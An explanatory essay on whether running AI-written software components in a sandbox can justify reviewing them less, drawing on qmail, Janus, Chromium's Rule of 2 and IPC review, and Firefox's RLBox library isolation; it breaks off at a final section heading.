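# Whether containment of deployed software justifies weaker review of AI-authored components

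## What containment and code review each protect against

Containment means limiting what a program can read, change or contact while it runs. A sandbox enforces those limits. It may be an operating-system process without most of the usual permissions, a container (an isolated group of processes on a shared machine) or a small virtual machine. In code review, a person or another program examines the code before anyone accepts it, looking for mistakes and for anything planted on purpose.

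Containment and code review now compete because AI models produce code faster than people can read it. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that research by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that defects per line of code have stayed roughly level while the source code in systems doubles about every 42 months. If both trends hold, the number of defects doubles too. Some teams now run AI-written code in a sandbox and read less of it. This practice rests on the claim that developers can safely check an AI-written component less closely when it runs inside a sandbox.

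The idea is older than AI coding. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) described Janus, a sandbox for the helper programs that early web browsers launched to open documents and play video. The paper starts from the assumption that an application "can do little harm" if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted. Brewer, one of the four Janus authors, described the aim in the lecture notes *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems* (1998) as safety rather than correctness, so the program can be broken as long as it can't hurt anything.

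A component is a part of a software system that people can write, check and contain separately from the rest. It is AI-authored if an AI model wrote most of its code, whether or not a person has read that code. The term is broader than "vibe coding", which Fowler uses in *Vibe Coding* to mean building software without looking at the code. Assurance is justified confidence that software does what it should and nothing harmful. Ways to get it include review, testing, mathematical proof and control over how people build the software.

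A sandbox enforces a boundary, and contained code that gains access beyond that boundary has escaped. Inside the boundary, the code still has its granted authority, which is everything it may legitimately do, including the data it may read and the services it may call. For example, a plugin that sends invoices has to read customer records, so its granted authority includes access to those records however good the sandbox is.

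### Three routes to harm

Code that somebody has put in a sandbox can still do damage, by three routes.

A flaw in the sandbox, or in the operating system beneath it, can let the contained code reach files, machines or networks that the sandbox was meant to protect.

A contained component can still misuse its granted authority. For example, an invoicing plugin could send customer records to a stranger or bill every customer twice. It could do either without crossing the containment boundary, because its job requires it to read records and send messages.

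A component can also do harm outside its sandbox. Installing a software package often runs code on a developer's laptop or a build server, well before the finished program runs in its sandbox. A developer may also reuse a routine from a contained program in one that has no sandbox.

People build runtime sandboxes to address boundary crossing. A sandbox limits misuse of granted authority only if someone has kept the grant small. It can block all network traffic, but once it lets the plugin send mail, it usually can't distinguish an invoice from a leak. It does nothing about harm before or outside the run, because it only operates during the run. Review happens before any of these harms can occur, so in principle it can help prevent all three, though reviewers miss many problems.

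In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder defined confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. This is harder than ordinary containment, and a sandbox that gives a program both the data and an open network connection falls well short of it. They also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can create false confidence in the system as a whole, especially when the mechanisms are logically impossible to defeat.

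### Bernstein's criterion

The clearest account of when containment makes flaws in code irrelevant to security is *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007). Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail server of the time. He offered $500 to the first person who could show a security hole in qmail. By 2007, more than a million servers ran qmail and no one had claimed the prize. In the paper, he asks which of his precautions had helped.

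Bernstein supposes that programmers leave one bug in every N words of code. A computer that holds 10,000N words then has about 10,000 bugs, and presumably many of them are security holes. Programmers can lower the bug rate or write less code, but some bugs will remain, so Bernstein also proposes reducing the amount of *trusted* code. He calls code untrusted when it cannot violate the user's security requirements, no matter what it does or how many bugs it has. All other code is trusted, whether or not anybody has confidence in it. By this definition, a film player that opens files from the web is trusted code. One of Bernstein's students found a flaw in such a player's library that let a rogue film read and modify the user's files.

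Bernstein's main example is the part of Sendmail that extracts an email address from the header of a message. In 2003 the researcher Mark Dowd found a security hole in it that let an attacker take complete control of a mail server just by sending it an email. Bernstein imagines running the same faulty code under an interpreter that restricts its input from the rest of the system to this one message and its effect on the system to printing one string, which the message determines.

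If a malicious message exploits the bug and takes complete control of the extractor, the attacker gains only the power to choose the address that the extractor prints. The sender of a message could already choose that address by typing it into the header, so nobody has to fix the bug for security reasons.

The argument assumes, as Bernstein states, that the user is content for the creator of a message to control the address that comes out. If a message combines attachments from several people, and the user requires that no attachment affect another, the interpreter has to impose more than two rules. Bernstein treats a program that decompresses JPEG images in the same way. He shows how ordinary Unix tools can deny it files, network connections and new processes, and cap its memory, until it can only read an image and write a bitmap. Here he also assumes that the processor does not leak secrets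 from one process to another, which he called debatable in 2007. Researchers later published Spectre, a family of processor flaws that allow such leaks.

In both examples, the sandbox limits the component's authority so much that an attacker who takes it over completely gains nothing, but few real components can function with so little authority.

The Netscape browser's "DNS helper" shows what happens when a confined program is granted more access. DNS translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number of the machine to contact, and Netscape left these lookups to a small separate program. Bernstein criticizes Goldberg and colleagues' confinement work, which kept the helper away from the local disk, something the helper had no need of. Then a bug turned up in a widely used DNS library. An attacker who used it to take over the helper could not read any files on the disk, but could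 modify all the DNS data that Netscape saw from then on, and so steal the user's web connections. Bugs in the helper could therefore still violate the user's security requirements, and somebody still needed to fix them, just as before the confinement.

Stopping the DNS helper from reading the disk is an application of least privilege, the principle that each program gets only the access its job needs, usually credited to Saltzer and Schroeder. Bernstein called it "fundamentally wrong". He argues that minimizing privilege removes access to operating-system resources (disk, network, other processes) that a program does not use, while minimizing trusted code requires checking whether the access it does use is enough to hurt someone. The DNS helper's remaining access was enough. It handled data from many sources, so making it untrusted would have meant redesigning it to prevent each source from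 altering the others' data, which forbidding access to resources could not achieve. Bernstein makes the same criticism of operating systems and virtual machines that advertise a small trusted core. He says their guarantee becomes meaningless as soon as one program handles data from more than one source, because an attacker's message in a mail reader can still be used to steal the other messages.

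Bernstein also criticized his own work. The qmail documentation had claimed that an intruder who controlled five of its programs still could not take over the system. In 2007 he pointed out that a hole in one of them, the program that sends mail to other sites, would have let an attacker steal and corrupt all outgoing mail. None of qmail's code ran in the kind of prison he was recommending, and he attributed its record to having very few bugs. So qmail's first decade is evidence for careful programming, while the case for his criterion rests on the logic of the examples and on an image viewer that a student rebuilt along these lines.

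### Is less damage worth anything?

Colyer reviewed the paper in a blog post of the same title, *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*. He accepted the argument overall but was unsure about the claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to security. bajamircea, in *Review of qmail's author retrospective on writing code free of security bugs*, a programmer's blog post, disagrees more plainly. He grants that the bug still needs fixing, but sees value in limiting the damage. An attacker who crashes an online shop has done less harm than one who leaves with the customers' names, addresses and credit cards. Goldberg and colleagues likewise wanted Janus only to confine any damage to the helper's own display window, its temporary files and a few other short-lived objects.

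Bernstein would not have denied that a crash does less harm than a theft; he says himself that minimizing privilege might reduce the damage from some holes. He is right that somebody must still find and fix the flaw, however little privilege the component has. But if a team has forty hours for review and code that would take two hundred hours to read, the size of the possible loss is a sensible guide to what to read. Least privilege can reduce that loss, so it can justify less review of a component. Only Bernstein's stricter condition could justify dropping the security review altogether, and even then the code could still give wrong results, such as an extractor that prints the wrong address.

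*Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), an advisory from the security company Qualys, describes an unplanned test of both positions. In 2005 Georgi Guninski published three flaws in qmail. Bernstein denied that they mattered, because exploiting them took gigabytes of memory and nobody gives that much to the program that receives incoming mail. The usual startup script did limit that program's memory, to about 7 megabytes on Debian Linux. Nobody fixed the flaws. Fifteen years later Qualys found that they also affected the program that delivers mail to local users, which an attacker can reach from outside. Of the many qmail packages Qualys examined, all limited the receiving program's memory and none limited the delivery program's. One of the flaws let an attacker run commands on a default installation as any user except root, the administrator account, and a few system accounts.

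This case gives each side some support. Containment kept the attacker from getting root. But the attacker did reach the users, whose mail and files a mail server exists to protect, and Bernstein had written in 2007 that most of qmail's code could do them that kind of harm. The case bears on the claim about sandboxes and review mainly because developers left a known flaw in place for fifteen years, relying on a limit on the running program to make it harmless. The limit was sound where they had set it, but the same flaw was also present in a program without the limit. Bernstein replied that he runs every qmail service under a memory cap and recommends that others do so. The containment would have held with that cap, but the packages Qualys examined did not ship with it.

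### Honest mistakes and hostile code

The flaws Guninski found were accidental mistakes in code written in good faith. A sandbox that copes with such mistakes may be useless against code written to escape it. For example, Goldberg and colleagues considered restraining a program by replacing the dangerous functions in its standard library with safe versions that check each request first. This works on programs that call the library, but a hostile program can bypass it and make the same requests to the operating system directly. They therefore built Janus as a separate process that intercepted the requests themselves and refused any that its rules did not explicitly allow. They acknowledged that their own prototype had a similar weakness, because it directed programs to a safe network proxy through a setting that only well-behaved programs consult. Saltzer and Schroeder had made the same distinction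 in 1975. They wrote that features that prevent mistakes can be good enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but that it would still be wrong to say that such a system provides any security.

Flaws in AI-authored code are mostly honest mistakes, but the code can also end up doing what an attacker wants. An attacker can take over a faulty component through its input, as with the Sendmail extractor. The code can also be malicious from the start if someone tampered with the model or with a package the model included.

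Hostile authorship also raises a problem for Bernstein's examples. His definition of untrusted code covers it, since it allows the code to behave arbitrarily badly, but his address extractor example assumes a hostile message and an honest programmer. Suppose the attacker wrote the extractor. It could print the attacker's address for messages from the user's bank and the correct address for all others. The user's replies to the bank would then go to the attacker. The extractor would still have followed both of the interpreter's rules, because it read one message and printed one string. The user could call this extractor untrusted only if they were content to let the programmer, as well as the sender, choose the address, and few users would be.

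A sandbox strong enough for hostile code also needs checking itself. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open an unwanted access path don't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. They concluded that the software which implements protection needs line-by-line inspection, and that it has to be small for the inspection to succeed. The Janus sandbox had about 2,100 lines, against more than 60,000 for ghostscript, one of the programs it contained. If careful review of the sandbox can replace careful review of the program, it saves a lot of work. Bernstein makes the same point about trusted code in general, arguing that labor-intensive methods are practical when there is little of it. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that Janus suited only programs that legitimately need few privileges. They expected trouble with web browsers, which need settings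 files, caches and wide access to the network.

### What the security agencies ask for

On 24 March 2026 the NCSC published a blog post by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, about AI-written software. Cybertzar's *All Articles* (2026), an index of security feeds, lists it as "Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that companies rent online. Chismon argued that AI-generated code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations, but also shows signs of a new way of making software.

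In the post, as quoted by ITPro, the NCSC asks how to limit what code can do even if it is "malicious, compromised, or unsafe", which covers hostile code, legitimate code under an attacker's control, and code with mistakes. It prefers known controls, in the form of rules and code, to having one AI restrain another. It also asks what hosting platforms could protect an organisation and its data "even if the code running is of poor quality".

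The NCSC's post proposes containment alongside checks on the code, so it does not support sandboxing instead of review. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists six proposals from the post. Two are the rule-based limits and the protective hosting. The other four concern how people make and check the code: models that write secure code by default, evidence of where a model came from, AI review of all code whether a person or a machine wrote it, and automated testing and documentation.

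The post is tentative and raises both the limits and the hosting as questions. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* quotes its statement that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce". Chismon did imagine a future in which AI code runs under tighter restrictions than the best of today's products, and suggested that AI could help with tasks such as maintaining the list of web addresses an application may contact. Such a list is a firm rule once it is in force, but it also defines part of what the application is allowed to do, so an AI that maintains it unsupervised is deciding how much the sandbox permits.

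Newer official advice is more definite about review. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (October 2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk of the code rises. A prototype or an internal tool that uses no sensitive data is at the low end, and authentication code that handles secrets or personal information, or supports critical infrastructure, is at the high end. This scale roughly matches how much authority the code is granted, and a team could apply it without knowing anything about the sandbox.

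### Assurance without reading

Reading the code is only one source of assurance, and a developer can give it up without replacing it with a sandbox. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser that AI agents write and thousands of installations depend on, though he rarely reviews its code. The parser works out the structure of bash and PowerShell commands. Netclaw, his AI assistant, uses the result to decide whether a command matches a pattern the user has already approved. If the parser gets a command wrong, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed.

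Instead of reading the code, Stannard relies on a narrow task and extensive testing. The parser does not judge whether a command is safe, and it stops with a warning when a command is too complex to analyse. After each change, tests compare the parser's output with the expected results for thousands of commands in under a minute. He took the bash examples from commands that AI models had actually issued, and failures in daily use are added to the collection. These tests are fair evidence of how the parser handles ordinary commands, but weaker evidence of how it handles a command designed to fool it. Stannard concedes that no collection can cover every combination. A mathematical proof that the parser follows its specification could, but it would require a full specification of bash, which no one has.

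Like Bernstein's address extractor, the parser takes in one piece of text and returns one result. Under his two rules, it could not touch a file or open a connection. It could still get a dangerous command approved, because here the user does care very much who controls the output. A sandbox would therefore add almost nothing to the parser's safety, which depends almost entirely on the tests. Stannard calls the project a rare exception and thinks developers should read most of the code AI writes for them, especially in applications that hold user data, secrets and connections to other systems.

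## How Chromium trades a sandbox against a safer language

Chromium is the open-source project from which Google builds the Chrome browser. Nearly all of its code handles data that strangers send over the internet, and most of it is in C++, a language in which a small mistake can let an attacker take over the program. The developers manage this danger with a guideline called the Rule of 2, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows new code to combine at most two of three hazards: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. The security team generally refuses a change that combines all three. Because a sandbox lowers the code's privilege, the rule lets developers use C++ on untrustworthy inputs inside one.

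An input is untrustworthy if it comes from an unproven source, or if its format is so complicated that programmers can't be sure of reading it correctly, though in practice a very simple format or a proven source is enough to make it trustworthy. A source is proven if there is cryptographic evidence that the data came from a company the project trusts, such as an Alphabet company in Chrome's case.

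An unsafe language is one without memory safety, such as C, C++ or assembly. Programs in these languages can read or write memory they should not access, and attackers can often use such errors to run their own code. Rust, Java, Python and several other languages prevent these errors. The rule's main purpose is to reduce them. The document cites Matt Miller of Microsoft, who found that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year. It also reports that in March 2019 only about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were not obviously memory corruption.

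The most privileged software on a computer is its firmware, the bootloader that starts the operating system, the kernel at the system's core, and any hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Processes that run under a person's account have less privilege, but they can still do anything that person can do with their files and logins. Chromium's main process, the "browser process", is one of these, and the project counts it as high privilege. The process that handles network traffic is meant to have slightly less privilege. Sandboxed helper processes and the renderers, which turn the code of a web page into what the user sees, have the least.

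### Decoding a PNG

PNG is a complex image format, and the C library that decodes it has had memory-corruption bugs that an attacker can trigger with a crafted image. If the browser process decoded the image with that library, all three hazards would be present.

Chromium gives the image file to a low-privilege process, which decodes it into a bitmap and sends that to the browser process in a message. The bitmap contains only a block of pixel values, its size, and a little information on how to interpret them, and it is all the browser process has to parse. If a malicious PNG takes over the decoder, the attacker can send any message they like, but the browser process will still read it with simple bitmap code and should end up with either a picture or a harmless failure.

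Some risk remains because the code that unpacks the message is C++ running at high privilege, and the message comes from a process that an attacker may control. Chromium accepts this risk for speed. The developers argue that confining possible bugs to a few small pieces of code is a big improvement, and that the unpacking code suits fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs.

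The arrangement looks like Bernstein's JPEG program, but it falls short of his criterion if one process decodes images from several sites. A hijacked decoder could then alter the other sites' images. Chromium addresses this separately by advising developers to handle data, where they can, in a renderer dedicated to the site it came from.

The PNG example is now out of date. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that Chromium finished moving to a PNG decoder written in Rust and removed the old C library from the browser it ships. In the same quarter, the developers replaced several C++ parsers that ran in separate processes with memory-safe ones. Performance is one reason to prefer a safer language. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the sandboxing that C++ needs under the rule as "rigid" and "performance-throttling", whereas new Rust components can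 run inside the browser process without that overhead. Firefox reduces the overhead differently, by containing some libraries inside a single process. A safe language also prevents the memory error itself, while a sandbox only limits what an attacker can do with it.

### The review that remains

Code needs ordinary review whether it is sandboxed or written in a safer language. Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires review from an owner of every directory a change touches. A change by a committer, a developer who can approve changes, needs approval from one other committer, and a change by anyone else needs approval from two. These requirements depend on who submits the code and where it sits in the project, not on whether it will run in a sandbox.

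Splitting a program into processes also creates a need to review the messages between them, called inter-process communication (IPC). Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel, and the messages it accepts to system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel.

The document's example is a message that requests the cookies for a web address from the browser process. A renderer showing someone's email normally requests only the email site's cookies, but an attacker who hijacks it can request the bank's. If the browser process returns cookies for any address it receives, the attacker gets the bank login even if the sandbox has no flaws.

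Reviewers therefore assume that an attacker already has full control of the sandboxed side. *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, 2022) lists what such an attacker might try, such as sending a negative size, repeating calls or making them in the wrong order, forging an identifier, or supplying a file name that points at the system's password file. Reviewers also ask whether the message should exist. Letting a renderer create a file at a tightly restricted location may be acceptable, but letting it create one anywhere never is, because that would defeat the sandbox.

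A design that gives the sender no way to supply false information is better still. For example, if the renderer states which site a page's saved data belongs to, a hijacked renderer could name the wrong one. dcheng and colleagues recommend giving each document its own channel, so that the browser process can rely on its own record of the site. They also want new messages to be added together with the code that uses them. Reviewers had missed at least one sandbox escape because they couldn't tell that renderers would be able to reach a new interface.

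This review has gaps because Chromium's tools can require an IPC reviewer only for the files that define messages and convert their contents, though a change elsewhere can alter what a message does. Early in 2026, Google used an AI agent to search the code and found a flaw more than 13 years old that could let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading local files. Google's description suggests a logic error, in which case neither a safer language nor a stronger renderer sandbox would have stopped it.

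Rust, the safer language in this trade, lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" and take over responsibility for memory from the compiler. Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines* require a designated expert to approve every such block, whether it comes from Chromium's own developers or from an outside library. Each block must be as small as possible, sit behind a safe interface, and have comments explaining why each precondition holds. Chromium strongly discourages its own developers from writing unsafe blocks and advises them to write a safe version first.

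Chromium holds Rust code to the same standard whether or not it runs in a sandbox. All code in a memory-safe language, including any unsafe blocks, must be fit for a high-privilege process before developers may use it anywhere in Chromium. This guards against the reuse of sandboxed code in a program that has no sandbox.

### Exceptions and the Windows network process

Chromium makes exceptions to its rule, allowing some C++ to handle untrustworthy data at high privilege. One exception is Protobuf, a common format for packing structured data, but any complex data inside it must still follow the rule. Another is RE2, a library that searches text for patterns. Its pattern language is limited, and developers have tested it against hostile input for years. A short list of simple types, such as web addresses and bitmaps in one particular format, is also exempt. These exceptions rest on simple formats,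 audits and heavy fuzzing, so Chromium does accept strong evidence about a small piece of code in place of both a sandbox and a safe language. The exemptions cover only reading the data safely, and a file path that unpacks without error can still point to a location it shouldn't.

The project also admits that some existing code breaks the rule, such as the network process on Windows, which is written in C++, handles plenty of untrustworthy data and has no sandbox by default. Elsewhere, the project calls the network service "a large, soft target" and places it in "the doom zone", where all three hazards overlap.

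To fix this, the developers turned the Windows network sandbox on by default in late 2025, in preparation for a full launch, but *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) undid the change on 8 December, citing a bug report. Even with the setting on, Chromium did not use the sandbox on Windows for ARM processors, because of an undiagnosed fault, or on older releases of Windows 10, which lacked a function the sandboxed process needed. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) described the sandbox as still an experiment. A mid-2026 version of Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* still listed the violation, and no entry in about four months of Chromium's 2026 log of sandbox changes turns the sandbox on by default.

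Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, lists the network process as unsandboxed on Android and Linux as well as Windows. A large violation of a rule for new code can persist in old code for years, particularly when fixing it means adding a sandbox to a component built without one.

### An unreliable author in place of an unsafe language

A team applying the rule to AI-written code might replace "unsafe language" with "author of unknown reliability". Code could then have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an author of unknown reliability, and high privilege.

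Containment does not need to replace review for memory errors, because Chromium assesses that risk by language, regardless of author. It treats C++ as unsafe even when its best engineers write it, so an AI-written C++ decoder belongs in the same sandbox as one written by a person. It treats Rust without unsafe blocks as safe whoever writes it, because the compiler enforces memory safety.

For mistakes other than memory errors, two of the three trades fail. The original rule permits C++ at high privilege when every input comes from a proven source, since an attacker normally has to supply bad data to exploit a memory error. But a logic error can do damage without an attacker. An AI-written program that clears out old files can delete the wrong ones when given ordinary input, so trusted inputs don't make up for an unreliable author.

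The second failure concerns how a team removes the hazard. A team can remove an unsafe language by rewriting the component in Rust, and a compiler will check most of the result. No compiler can certify an author, so the team would have to establish by review, testing or proof that the code is reliable. The rule would then amount to "use a sandbox or get assurance some other way", which restates the claim that containment can replace review without arguing for it.

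Low privilege carries over to AI-authored components better than a safer language does, because a sandbox limits what code can reach regardless of the type of flaw. But a component with a logic error can still misuse the permissions it has without escaping the sandbox. Chromium's developers call these bugs "application-semantic vulnerabilities" and hope to give them more attention once memory errors are rarer.

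Willison likens the Rule of 2 to his "lethal trifecta", a warning about AI agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Both list hazards that should not all be combined, but Willison's list addresses a different danger. It helps people decide what an agent may do while it runs, and has no bearing on how closely they should read the code it writes.

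### Chromium's policy on AI-written code

Chromium's AI Coding Policy permits AI-written code, but authors must review and understand every change before they send it to anyone else, and should be able to answer a reviewer's questions about it. Two committers must still approve the change, and a committer who submits AI-written code counts as one of the two human reviewers. Anyone who submits changes they don't understand risks losing committer status and, after a warning, being banned. When a person comments on a change submitted by an AI agent, the agent's operator must write the reply. The policy does not relax these requirements for code that will run in a sandbox.

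Byers (2025), in *AI coding policy*, told Chromium developers, based on what he called anecdotal evidence, that owners were finding review harder because there were more changes and some were of lower quality. In April 2026 the project also tightened its requirements for becoming a committer. Ravichandran (2026), in *Committer Requirements regarding AI code*, announced that candidates must show through their qualifying patches that they can produce good code themselves, even if an AI wrote the first draft.

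Google has meanwhile automated much of the work that surrounds human review. By July 2026, language models were drafting candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. A second agent picked the best candidate, other agents wrote tests, and a developer then reviewed the fix. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI tools also scan incoming changes, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Google describes these scans as an addition to its existing security testing.

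Chromium uses its list of sandboxed processes to help judge how severe a bug is. If a process is sandboxed on only some platforms, the project bases its rating on the least protected platform. A sandbox can therefore lower the priority of a bug that reviewers missed, but the code still had to pass the same review to be accepted.

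## How Firefox contains libraries it does not trust

Chromium usually contains a risky component by running it in its own process. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, does the same for large jobs such as decoding video, but considers it impractical for small libraries. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains that every extra process takes up a fixed amount of memory, and that programmers have to rewrite the surrounding code to wait for its replies. It adds that nobody would seriously consider doing this for something like the parser that reads XML, a text format for structured data. Firefox instead contains some libraries with a system called RLBox, which keeps them in the process that uses them.

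*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox and the kind of attack it was built to stop. Firefox uses dozens of outside libraries, almost all written in C, to decode images, sound, fonts and other content. These libraries run inside the renderer, so an attacker who takes over one controls the page and can act as the user on that site. In the paper's example, a woman reading her Gmail follows a link to a page on sites.google.com, where a sound file exploits a flaw in the audio decoder. The attacker can then read and send email as her. The renderer's sandbox doesn't prevent this because it protects the files on her disk, and her email isn't stored there.

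### Into WebAssembly and back

In Firefox, RLBox uses WebAssembly to keep a library out of the rest of the process's memory. WebAssembly is a simple instruction format that browsers use to run programs from websites at high speed. When Mozilla builds Firefox, a compiler called Clang turns the library's C code into WebAssembly. A tool called wasm2c translates the WebAssembly back into C, and Clang compiles the result along with the rest of the browser, so users receive ordinary machine code. According to an earlier Mozilla post, this work is done in advance because compiling on the user's machine would have to be repeated for every sandbox, whereas several processes can share finished code.

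The round trip is useful because WebAssembly can't express everything that C can. A WebAssembly program works in a single block of memory, and its pointers are positions in that block instead of real memory addresses. The C code that wasm2c produces keeps this restriction and can't jump to unexpected parts of the browser. If an attacker exploits a bug that makes the library write to the wrong place, the write still lands inside the block. Engineers call this technique software fault isolation, because the program's own code enforces the limits.

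Calls into such a sandbox are quick. In the researchers' prototype, which used Google's older Native Client system instead of WebAssembly, an empty call took 0.22 microseconds. An ordinary function call took 0.02 microseconds, and a call to a separate process, using a standard way of waiting for the reply, took 7.4 microseconds. An image decoder may make a call for every row of pixels, so these differences add up over an image.

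### Why the compiler rejects unchecked values

A library confined to its own memory can still return unsafe data. Firefox uses that data outside the sandbox, with the renderer's full privileges, and the original code trusted it completely because it came from another part of the same program. Narayan and colleagues report making "numerous mistakes" while changing that code, and they found many of the bugs only after building RLBox to help detect them.

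RLBox uses the compiler to look for missing checks. Every value in C++ has a type, such as `int` for a whole number, and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value of one type where an incompatible type is required. RLBox gives values from the sandbox their own types, so a whole number from the library arrives as `tainted<int>`. The two types are identical in memory, but RLBox provides no automatic conversion from tainted to ordinary. A program with an `if` statement that depends on a tainted number doesn't compile. Adding to a tainted number is allowed, but the sum is also tainted.

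To get an ordinary number out, the programmer has to supply a function that checks it. If the library can still reach the memory holding the value, RLBox copies the value out before running the check. Otherwise the library could change the value after Firefox checked it but before Firefox used it. RLBox automatically checks that pointers point into the sandbox. The library can call back into Firefox only through functions that a developer has registered, and the arguments it passes are tainted as well.

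Deian Stefan, one of RLBox's creators, told UC San Diego that without such a type system it would be extremely difficult to make sure developers put the right checks in the right places. But the compiler doesn't verify that a check is correct. It would accept one that approves every number, and the paper's security claims assume that the checks are correct. Programmers can also remove the taint without a check, by calling a function whose name marks the value as unverified, and reviewers can search for that name.

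### A position in a line of text

Graphite, a font library, lays out text in fonts that carry their own layout rules. It groups characters into clusters and returns each cluster's starting position in the text. Firefox uses that position to look up the character in its own copy of the text and to record which shape to draw there.

Suppose the text has ten characters, so the valid positions run from 0 to 9, and a malicious font has taken over Graphite. Graphite returns position 5,000,000. Without a check, Firefox would read far past the end of the text and could then write a drawing record at the same distance into its own memory, overwriting whatever was there. The attacker chooses the position and has some influence over the record, which may be enough to take control of the renderer. Graphite would not have to leave its block of memory, because Firefox would do the writing. Security engineers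 call Firefox a "confused deputy" here, meaning a program that misuses its authority because a less privileged program has misled it.

In the source code of Firefox 91, Mozilla's developers prevent this by requiring the position to be less than the length of the text. If it isn't, Firefox abandons the layout. They left several other values unchecked and wrote their reasons beside each one. A wrong character width, for example, can leave text missing or badly spaced, but it can't corrupt memory. One comment reads "The worst that can happen is a bad rendering". The developers made these decisions value by value in the change that introduced the checks, *Add RLBox verifications to tainted data from sandboxed libGraphite*. They had to understand what Firefox does with each number, but not how Graphite calculates it.

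### The cost in time, memory and work

Narayan and colleagues tested their prototype with six libraries: two image decoders, two video decoders, an audio decoder and zlib, which decompresses web pages. They loaded 11 websites ten times each, on a desktop computer with the browser limited to two processor cores, and took the medians. With software fault isolation, pages took 3% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 25%. With a separate process for each sandbox, pages took 13% longer and peak memory use rose by 18%. The process sandbox needed careful tuning to reach 13%, and a straightforward version slowed page loading by 167%. Videos played at the same frame rate as before. Most JPEG images took 23 to 32% longer to decode with software fault isolation, and heavily compressed ones about 80% longer, though the delay was under 1.5 milliseconds.

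Production Firefox uses WebAssembly, which was slower at the time. The researchers measured the slowdown by laying out text in a Graphite font ten times, changing the size each time so that Firefox couldn't reuse earlier results. The library ran 85% slower and font rendering as a whole ran 50% slower, while peak memory rose by less than 1%. They judged that users wouldn't notice, because the network and heavy media account for most of the time spent waiting for a page.

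Moving a library into RLBox took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines to Firefox. The average time is probably optimistic, because RLBox's creators did the work and didn't count the days they spent on the JPEG and PNG decoders, which they moved while still building the system. Those two decoders needed 25 of the 35 distinct checks.

Each check was only a few lines long, but the researchers found the checks the hardest part of the job. For the JPEG decoder, a developer could check that each row of pixels fits in the memory Firefox has set aside for the picture, or that the row number is no greater than the image's height, as the library's specification states. The second check is safe only if Firefox's own code behaves correctly whenever the library follows its specification, so a developer who chooses it has to be confident of that too.

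### What Mozilla stopped worrying about

Firefox began sandboxing Graphite in version 74 for Linux and version 75 for Mac, both released in 2020. At the end of 2021, Firefox 95 brought RLBox to every supported platform and began sandboxing Hunspell, a spelling checker, and Ogg, a library for an audio and video file format. The next version did the same for Expat, which parses XML, and WOFF2, which unpacks web fonts. Mozilla's current documentation, *RLBox sandboxing*, lists these five libraries and SoundTouch, an audio library.

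None of the six libraries in the prototype's performance tests is on that list. Mozilla says some components are poorly suited to sandboxing because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or would become too slow. The gap matters because a flaw in libwebp, another image decoder that RLBox doesn't cover, led to an emergency release of Firefox in 2023. Someone soon brought up libwebp on Mozilla's tracking page for sandboxed libraries.

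In 2021, Mozilla said it could treat the libraries that RLBox does cover as untrusted code and that, "assuming we did it right", even a previously unknown flaw in one of them should pose no threat to Firefox. It expected protection from accidental defects and from tampering with the library, and less need to rush when a library's maintainers announced a flaw. Mozilla also extended its bug bounty to researchers who get past the sandbox without finding a flaw in the library. They can assume that the library is hostile and attack the checks, just as Chromium assumes that a renderer is hostile when reviewing its messages.

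Firefox's use of RLBox is a case of containment replacing scrutiny. RLBox lets developers concentrate on the few dozen places where a library's output enters the browser, instead of hunting for every memory error in the library. Narayan and colleagues wrote of outside libraries that "we do not necessarily understand their internals, nor do we want to", and a team with a large AI-written component might well feel the same.

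But containment saves work only while it is in place. People can build Firefox without the WebAssembly step, and builds for some less common processors leave it out automatically. The library then runs as ordinary code with no isolation. According to Mozilla's documentation, Hunspell and WOFF2 can store the address of a browser function in a global variable. Under WebAssembly each sandbox has its own copy of the variable, but without WebAssembly they all share one, so one part of the browser could redirect another's calls. WOFF2's code now avoids the problem, and Hunspell is safe only because Firefox runs it on a single thread. Mozilla's automated tests don't cover these builds, so the documentation advises developers to read the relevant functions instead of relying on tests. As with the memory limit around qmail, someone has to review code again if it was safe only because of its container.

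### Missing checks and wrong ones

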